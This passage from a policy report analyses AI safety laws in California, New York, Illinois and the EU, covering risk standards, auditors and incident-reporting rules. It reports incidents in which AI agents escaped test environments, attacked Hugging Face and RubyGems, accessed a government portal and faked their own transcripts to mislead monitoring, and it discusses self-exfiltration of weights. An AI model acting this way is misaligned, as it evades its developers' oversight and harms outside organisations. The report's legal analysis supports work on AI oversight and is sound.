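| Biology | A threshold, the assessment and its results, and any mitigations | Accidents without a weapon; attacks that could not exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion | Scenarios, tests, an estimate, tiers and a safety margin, for attacks and accidents | Nothing on the ground of size alone |
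| Cyber intrusion | The same, for unsupervised attacks that could exceed the threshold | Attacks that people supervise; smaller losses | The same, for supervised and unsupervised attacks | Minor attacks that are neither large-scale nor sophisticated |
| Persuasion | Nothing, unless it contributes to a listed pathway | The election result | The same, for harmful manipulation | Persuasion that could not affect large populations or important decisions |
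| Petty fraud | Nothing, unless one unsupervised operation could exceed $1 billion | Ordinary scams | A place on the initial list and a reason for removing it | Full analysis |

For California, the developer would summarise its assessments in Heron's transparency report. For the EU, it would send the AI Office a fuller report that explains why each risk is acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. For example, the developer might discover a month after release that users can remove Heron's biology safeguards with a few hours of extra training.

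The Code also requires the developer to judge the model's overall risk. This matters because a model can combine its abilities. Heron might telephone an employee, persuade her to reveal a password and then take over the network. California's SB 53 does not require a separate assessment of persuasion, but it does require the developer to assess the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack like this one. A developer that never measured how persuasive Heron is could underestimate that risk.

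## The standard an assessment must meet and who judges it

Suppose the developer of Heron, the model in the previous section, has finished testing it and added safeguards. The developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to release the model. The definition of harm determines which risks the developer has to examine, while a separate acceptability standard determines how much of each risk may remain. The two are easy to confuse because statutes often put them in one phrase. In "unreasonable risk of critical harm", for example, "critical harm" is the definition and "unreasonable" is the standard.

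### Four standards

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, combined a duty of care with a ban. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol that would fulfil its duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the finished model posed such a risk anyway, the developer could not release it or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. A developer could therefore meet the duty of care and still be barred from releasing its model.

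An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. This standard is harder to meet because it requires confidence in the result as well as careful conduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) defended that version's ban as the least Californians should expect of the industry, since it applied only in "extreme cases".

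SB 1047's definitions do not explain "unreasonable", so courts would probably have turned to negligence law. A well-known test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) treats the failure to take a precaution as unreasonable if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose Heron leaves a 1 in 200 chance each year of an attack that kills 200 people. At the Department of Transportation's $13.7 million per death, L is $2.74 billion and P × L is $13.7 million. A customer check that removed the risk for $5 million a year would be required on this test, while one that cost $40 million would not. Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, and in practice nobody knows P to within a factor of 10.

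The original RAISE Act had a similar ban. In the June 2025 text, section 1421(2) of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk". "Deploy" included the developer's own use of a model, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place. The 2026 amendment replaced this text with California's approach.

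SB 53 sets no limit on the remaining risk. A large developer has to follow the framework it has published, and no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The good-faith defence protects a statement only if it was honest and reasonable. If Heron's developer sincerely announced that Heron could not help anyone grow a virus, but had tested only an older model, the defence would probably fail. The defence does not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

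A developer that finds its framework too strict can change it. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so the public may learn of a weaker framework only after the developer has started using it.

The EU AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not set a limit on how much risk may remain. Signatories of the Code of Practice set their own acceptance criteria, justify them to the AI Office, and may not proceed with a model that fails them.

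| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 text | SB 53 | EU AI Act with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on remaining risk | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Acceptance criteria |
| Who sets the limit | The courts, case by case | The courts, case by case | The developer, if it chooses to | The provider, subject to challenge by the AI Office |
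| Release despite a large known risk | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful if the framework allows it and the report is accurate | Not until the model meets the criteria |

### What a disclosure standard leaves out

Suppose the figures for Heron are much worse, and the developer estimates that even with its safeguards there is a 1 in 20 chance each year of an attack that kills more than 100 people. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, an attorney general could have argued in court that releasing the model was unlawful. Under SB 53, the release is lawful if the developer's framework only requires senior managers to review such results, they do so, and the transparency report summarises the finding accurately. All three laws include such deaths in their definition of harm, but under SB 53 this mainly requires the developer to write about the risk.

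Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects for this reason to using SB 53 as a model for federal law. It points out that the act does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on the market. The act's findings state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no operative section requires such care.

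The act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). A document without any mitigation would arguably not be a framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. The group therefore goes slightly too far in saying that a company could publish a framework that says it does essentially nothing about these risks, though a framework with feeble mitigation would probably pass.

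Defenders of disclosure answer that legislators do not yet know enough to write a stricter rule. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits leaves people exposed. Published assessments give governments the evidence to write better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes disclosure as an information infrastructure for future policy.

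This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but it assumes that the disclosures are complete and accurate. Singer and colleagues credit SB 53's approach with empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation finds that the law gives them no systematic way to do so. The text supports the critics, because it lets officials read documents and seek penalties but gives them no right to test a model or inspect a laboratory. Legislators dropped independent audits from the bill, and these would have begun only in 2030, according to the California State Assembly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which first outlined the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows, had called for independent verification.

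Disclosure also makes it easier for a company to tell whether it is complying. It knows what its framework promises, but might wait years for a court to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. An attorney general can prove a broken promise more easily than a 5 per cent chance of an attack. But this gives companies a reason to promise little and word it vaguely, because precise commitments are the easiest to break.

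SB 53 also leaves negligence law in place, so a standard of reasonable care still applies, though a court would usually consider it only after people had died. If Heron contributed to an attack, victims could use the developer's published assessment to show that the developer knew of the danger.

### California's attorney general and emergency office

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the act does not provide for a court order to stop a dangerous release. New York's original text provided for both injunctions and penalties.

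On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, a frontier developer, under older laws. The suit concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

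The nuisance claim partly supplies the standard that SB 53 lacks. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which is close to asking whether the risk was unreasonable. The state also seeks injunctions, which may matter more than the penalties it requests, because those are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

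California's Office of Emergency Services mainly collects information. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce a yearly anonymised report on incidents. SB 53 does not let it reject a framework as inadequate.

Singer and colleagues list choices that California faces as it implements the act, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Their report has unusually close links to the people who will make those choices and the people they will affect. Co-author Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, works at Anthropic.

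### New York's office and the EU AI Office

New York's amended law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It might specify how much detail a developer must give about its capability thresholds. It could not lower the 50-person threshold or add a ban on unreasonable risk by rule, because an agency cannot rewrite the statute it implements. The National Law Review treats the office as a distinguishing feature of New York's law.

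The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The office can also question a provider's acceptance criteria directly, which no official can do under SB 53.

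### Illinois's auditors and TechNet's objection

Illinois assigns part of the judging to private auditors. Large developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028, which WTOP describes as the first such requirement in the country. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the requirement, and its representative Ninia Linero told a committee in May 2026 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certifications.

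A sharper definition of harm would answer only a small part of this objection. An auditor might face any of these questions:

- Is a risk inside the definition? An auditor may have to decide whether a cyberattack on a hospital supplier could seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. Definitions of "serious injury" and "incident" would make this easier.
- Did the developer follow its framework? If the framework promises to block 998 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, the auditor can count. If it promises "appropriate safeguards", the auditor has to decide what is appropriate, however precisely the law defines harm.
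- Is the remaining risk acceptable? The auditor has to weigh uncertain probabilities against the benefits of the model. A definition that says "51 deaths" does not say what chance of 51 deaths is too high.

Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, says the bill's audits cover only compliance with the framework. He points out that an auditor could confirm that a company did everything it had promised, and the model could still be risky to release. TechNet therefore overstates how much the auditors will have to decide. Wisor wants later laws to have them decide more.

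Better-written frameworks would help TechNet more than a better definition of harm. SB 1047 required developers to write their protocols objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. New York's original act required records of tests that outsiders could replicate. Legislators could restore either clause without changing the definition.

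TechNet is right that the auditors have no common standard. An Illinois auditor will check a developer against the developer's own document, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most at stake, both supported the bill despite this problem.

### Registered auditors and independent verifiers

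California has begun to regulate AI auditors, but developers do not need an audit to do business there. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register with the Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations". An executive order on 18 September moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Having an audit may help a developer in a lawsuit over harm.

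Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They cannot review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. But a developer can still choose and pay its auditor. AB 1405's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, acknowledges this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with laboratories so that they keep getting work.

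Evidence from another field suggests that this pressure changes results. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, economists randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution much more accurately than auditors whom the factories had chosen and paid, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI evaluations are harder to recheck than smokestack readings, but evaluators whom developers choose and pay have the same incentive as the factories' auditors.

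Experts convened by Newsom have suggested a similar change. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that their November 2026 recommendations include licensing verifiers and considering whether state officials should assign them to companies. The state, rather than the companies, would also set baseline safety standards, according to the governor's announcement, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). Verifiers would turn these standards into tests and send regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

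One option considered in September's executive order, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), was to verify frameworks and risk assessments against standards that a verification organisation deemed adequate. A private body would then have decided how much safety was enough. The November version instead leaves that decision to officials, who would be more accountable for it but would still have to write standards that no government has yet agreed on.

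Two of the recommendations would each avoid part of the problem. Under the first, state officials could order a model's immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of a serious risk of losing human control, without estimating casualties. The second would let the state cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems. An inspector could check compliance with the cap without judging how much risk remains, although whoever sets the cap would have to make that judgment first.

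None of this was law as of 7 December, when the legislature was due to return. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

### Deemed compliance

A deemed-compliance clause lets a developer satisfy one law by complying with another. This saves duplicate work, but the other law's definition of harm and standard of safety can then replace those of the first.

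SB 53 has a narrow provision that lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule for this purpose if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that opts in violates California law if it fails to report under the federal rule. The provision does not affect the duty to have a framework.

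Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which is separate from SB 315, would protect developers from liability for critical harm. The bill defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by weapons or by crimes a model commits unsupervised. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before release. The protection would not cover a developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

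Most of the laws in this field use a severity threshold to add to a developer's responsibilities, but SB 3444 would remove liability once a disaster was large enough. Suppose a careless developer releases a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon. If 99 people die, their families can sue for negligence, but if 100 die, the harm counts as "critical" and the developer is immune, provided it has the required documents.

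The bill would also offer alternatives to developers with a substantially similar protocol. One is to agree "to be bound by" the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. On a literal reading, a company could sign up, break its commitments and keep the protection. Another is an agreement that gives a federal agency access to the company's models for evaluation. The bill does not require the models to do well in the evaluation, and it mentions cyber and biological risks only as examples, so the agency might never test whether the models can help someone make chemical weapons. A developer could also rely on its compliance with another state's substantially similar framework.

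Protection from lawsuits can be a fair exchange if developers have to do more to earn it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect developers from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to win business. Ball's plan would require an outside body to judge a developer's precautions before the developer gets protection, whereas SB 3444 would accept a protocol the developer designed itself, without testing whether it was any good.

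### Who can change the definitions

| Law | Which models and developers it covers | Which harms count |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | A state agency could change the computing threshold by regulation from 2027, with a board's approval | The legislature, although the dollar figures would have risen with inflation |
| SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | The legislature |
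| EU AI Act | The Commission can change the computing threshold by delegated act | The European Parliament and Council |

Critics of SB 1047 worried that it would become obsolete if officials could not add measures other than computing power. They feared it would cover routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The agency's power to adjust the computing threshold would have addressed only part of this concern.

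California's legislature kept more of the power to update SB 53 for itself. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but the final act only has the Department of Technology make recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that this may work in a state whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. It argues that a federal law would need an agency with the power to update it, because Congress can take years to make a change that everyone agrees is necessary.

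The EU's definition of systemic risk is just as hard to amend, but the Code's list of four specified risks is not part of the Act. The AI Office can update the Code with industry and outside experts, so it could add, without new legislation, a risk that every signatory must assess.

There is a good argument for treating the definitions of models and harms differently. Officials can revisit how much computing power marks the frontier as the technology changes, since that is a technical question, but elected legislators should decide how many deaths make a catastrophe, because that is a political one. The argument is less convincing for pathways. Whether AI has created a new way to kill large numbers of people is mostly a matter of evidence, but SB 53's yearly review does not cover pathways.

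## Which incidents must be reported

SB 53 and the EU AI Act have separate definitions for the risks that developers must assess in advance and the incidents they must report to the authorities after they happen. The two definitions set different thresholds for harm. Under SB 53, a developer only has to assess risks to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property, but it may have to report an event that injured one person. It usually does not have to report a dangerous event that has not yet hurt anyone.

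### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a critical safety incident. The text in AGORA lists four kinds:

- Stolen or altered weights. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
- Loss of control. People lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
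- Deception. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Nobody has to be hurt.

Suppose a model that runs a warehouse's forklifts keeps them running after being told to stop. If a forklift breaks a worker's leg, the developer has to report the accident. If the forklifts destroy $30 million of stock but injure no one, the developer does not have to report it, because property damage is reportable only when it amounts to catastrophic harm.

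The rule on stolen weights has a similar gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until it led to a death or an injury. The whistleblower part of SB 53 has a wider version of this rule that also covers property damage or loss, but it only helps determine which employees the law protects, not what the company must report.

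The reporting duty is less clear when an attack kills fewer people than it could have. Suppose a model helps a group make enough nerve agent to kill several hundred people, but the release goes wrong and kills 20. The more natural reading is that the catastrophic risk did not materialise, since it is defined as a risk of more than 50 casualties. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, so on that reading the developer would not have to report the attack. One could also say that the risk did materialise, with fewer victims than expected.

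Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. The model has to deceive its developer, so lying to a customer does not count. The law makes an exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior". The exception would not cover a model that falsified its activity log during an ordinary programming test, because the testers were not trying to provoke deception. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this category and describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised.

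### Deadlines and contents

| Law | Usual deadline | When the time starts | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | 24 hours |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | When the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | No separate rule |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the provider learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

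When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer has good reason to believe on 1 March that a loss of control injured someone, and confirms it on 8 March. New York's law would require a report by 4 March. California's SB 53 does not define "discovering", so the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 8 March and had until 23 March to report it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in 2027, so neither applied to the incidents of 2026.

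In California, a developer has to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced that they would use them to attack a hospital the next day, the theft would not qualify as a critical safety incident, because nobody had been injured yet. The 24-hour rule would not apply when a warning would be most useful.

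In California, a developer's report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may add information later. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a company attacked by an AI agent could file its own report. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

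### The EU's serious incident

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

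One victim is enough here too, and the definition sets no minimum amount of damage. If the forklifts had destroyed $30 million of stock in Europe, that would probably have counted as serious harm to property.

The list leaves out public security and society as a whole, two of the interests in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Suppose a provider discovers after an election that its model persuaded half a million people with false stories about a candidate. The provider may have had to assess that risk beforehand, but the event is a serious incident only if it breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights.

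Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this whole duty depends on the definition of a serious incident, which is uncertain. The Act distinguishes a model, essentially a set of weights, from an AI system, a product built around a model. Its drafters wrote the definition for systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

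The definition of a reportable incident causes the most difficulty with cyberattacks. A cyberattack that copies data usually injures nobody, and the Institute notes that "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects. Under a literal reading, the reporting duty would not cover many of the attacks that frontier models can now carry out.

The European Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. One example they give is "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Institute infers from the word "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches that their models directly or indirectly led to.

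The Institute's reading fits the purpose of the duty, which is to inform officials of dangers that only the company can see. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, so a provider facing a fine could argue that the Act lists four outcomes and a data breach is not one of them. Courts are usually reluctant to punish a company for breaking a rule that the legislation does not state. This argument is weaker for a company that signed the Code, because it has accepted the wider wording.

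### The break-in at Hugging Face

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July test took part in the attack on Hugging Face that led to California's lawsuit. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

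The break-in clearly involved a loss of control, but not the death or bodily injury that SB 53 requires for that kind of incident. It was also an unsupervised cyberattack, which the law lists as one way a model can create catastrophic risk, but nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

The best argument that California law required OpenAI to report the attack is that the agents may have deceived it. The Institute for Law & AI describes agents that successfully faked their own transcripts, the records of what they had done. If they did this to mislead OpenAI's monitoring, they used deception against their developer. The exception for tests probably would not apply, because OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not deception. The deception must also have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Faked records that help hundreds of agents attack an outside company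 seem to meet that requirement, but the Institute is right that a developer cannot make this judgment with confidence.

Under SB 53, the model must also be a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the break-in. SB 53 covers unreleased models too, but public data do not confirm whether this one's training exceeded the threshold.

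Whether a model has been released does matter in the EU, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. The incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. The Institute argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident within the Act, and that a useful report would then have to cover the internal model as well. The attack meets the definition of a reportable incident only as a serious cybersecurity breach, because it caused no physical damage and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law.

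OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. This does not settle whether it was legally required to, because a company can report an event without accepting that it had to. If OpenAI also reported it in California, the public might not know, since SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

### Other incidents of 2026

In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, though it did report the later event at Hugging Face, which raises much the same legal questions. The Institute suggests that uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of the reason. OpenAI may also have considered the RubyGems event less serious.

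In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Access to health records can harm people, but it does not in itself meet California's requirement of bodily injury. The requirement would have been met if the agents had also disrupted the portal and a patient had become dangerously ill because of a delay. In the EU, a privacy breach counts only if it infringes obligations under EU law, which would not normally cover an Australian agency's records. The most likely ground for reporting is again a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

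Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. In such tests, a model is instructed to attack a target, and a setup mistake can put a real company within its reach. The model may breach that company while still following its instructions, so it is doubtful whether Anthropic lost control of it in the sense SB 53 requires. Even if it did, the incident would count under SB 53 only if it also caused an injury. The EU's wider reading covers the breaches more easily because it does not depend on whether the model disobeyed anyone. It is unclear whether Anthropic reported the breaches to either authority, and a public announcement would not satisfy either duty.

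| Incident | SB 53 | EU serious incident | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Loss of control, but no reported injury | Only as a serious cybersecurity breach | No |
| Australian portal, June | Loss of control, but no reported injury | Only as a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face, July | Loss of control, but no reported injury; possibly deception | Only as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
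| Anthropic's three breaches | Cyberattacks, but no reported injury; loss of control doubtful | Only as a serious cybersecurity breach | Unclear |

These cases are only part of the total. The attorney general's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, California learned about most of these events through an investigation and still knows little about them.

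### The study of escalation criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rules of this kind catch the events they should. It sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, drawing on rules for disease outbreaks, banking, aviation and nuclear accidents. It applies the criteria to ten incidents, then changes details of each to see when the result changes. Under the criteria, five incidents called for international coordination, two for a lesser alert, and three for neither.

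Their main criticism of the existing laws is that most triggers wait for confirmed harm. In the EU definition, they make a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. In SB 53, they find that only deception works without harm. They propose reporting before harm when three conditions hold:

1. There is little time to intervene.
2. Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
3. No single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

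The theft of model weights can meet all three criteria. The developer sees the theft but not what the thieves do with the weights. A hospital may later treat the victims without knowing that an AI model played a part. The study's criteria would therefore require immediate escalation of weight theft, loss of developer control, and help with weapons of mass destruction. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

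The study also criticises rules that judge each incident separately. Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexualised images of people without their consent at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. One such image might rank as a moderate harm, but millions of them are a severe one. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance deal with this by making firms add together related incidents that have the same cause.

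Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If every such week counted as an incident, the company would have to report every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting abnormal changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. If the number of users stayed the same, a rise from 0.07 to 0.10 per cent would add more than 200,000 people and could trigger a report. Companies would first have to measure the same thing in the same way, which they do not yet do.

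The study's ten incidents cannot represent every kind of AI risk, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. The study used the incidents to test its own criteria, but based its conclusions about SB 53 and the EU Act mostly on reading the laws. It also quotes the whistleblower version of SB 53's rule on stolen weights, which includes property damage. The version that governs reporting omits property damage, so the gap on this point is larger than the study claims.

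### Reporting before harm occurs

The strongest reason to require earlier reports is that authorities could still act on them. If a model's weights were stolen, they could warn likely targets and try to trace the thieves. A report that arrives after the first death mainly helps prevent further deaths.

Earlier reports would also reveal patterns. If three companies' agents escaped through the same weakness in testing software, each company might treat its own case as a minor mistake, but an office that received all three reports could see the common cause. SB 53 does not currently authorise the state to share incident reports with other developers, so the Institute for Law & AI wants the state to be able to send them confidential alerts.

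The Institute would make four kinds of event reportable in California even if no harm results: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure. Developers would also have to report any death or serious injury to which a model materially contributed through one of the law's catastrophic pathways, including the 20 deaths in the failed nerve agent attack. The duty would extend to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, however much computing power it used to train them.

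The Institute prefers these categories because people can observe the events, whereas a developer has to guess whether a risk has "materially increased". Cyberattacks and thefts can be observed, but "circumvention" is less precise. A programming agent that edits one file it was told to leave alone has arguably circumvented a control, and a duty to report every such case would be hard to follow.

California's time limit for reporting starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may never face a deadline. The Institute would therefore require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim noticed the attack before the developer did, which suggests that such a requirement could matter as much as the definition of a reportable incident.

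California is considering some of these changes. Newsom's September executive order asked for ways to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent escapes from testing environments and recommends wider incident reporting. The recommendations would also cut the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters.

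### Over-reporting and exposure of secrets

Critics of earlier reporting worry that officials would receive too many reports to notice the important ones. Companies that fear a penalty have a reason to report anything doubtful, especially when the definition of an incident is vague. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) compares a proposed framework that uses the term "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

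The number of reports depends on which incidents the law covers. A small office could read 800 a year, which is about three each working day. If developers had to report every agent that edited the wrong file, the total could be far higher. Legislators could require prompt reports when a model reaches systems outside the company or someone steals its weights, and a quarterly summary of escapes that the developer contained. This would lose some detail about minor events but keep urgent reports easy to find.

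A detailed report can also be dangerous because it might explain how an agent escaped or which weakness it used, and hackers would have reason to target an office that collected such reports. SB 53 already exempts the reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. A company could also leave technical details out of its first report and supply them after fixing the weakness. The danger justifies limiting what a report contains and who can read it, but it does not justify keeping the event from the authorities.

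The fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. A company that reports 80 losses of control gives an attorney general evidence against it. Under the Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in it may still be damaging. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the EU could shield reporting companies from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. But an AI company's mistake may mostly endanger other people, whereas a pilot's mistake also endangers the pilot. Full immunity would let a careless developer escape punishment by reporting each new attack. A narrower rule could protect the company from penalties based on the report itself but leave it liable for the harm and for failing to fix a known problem.
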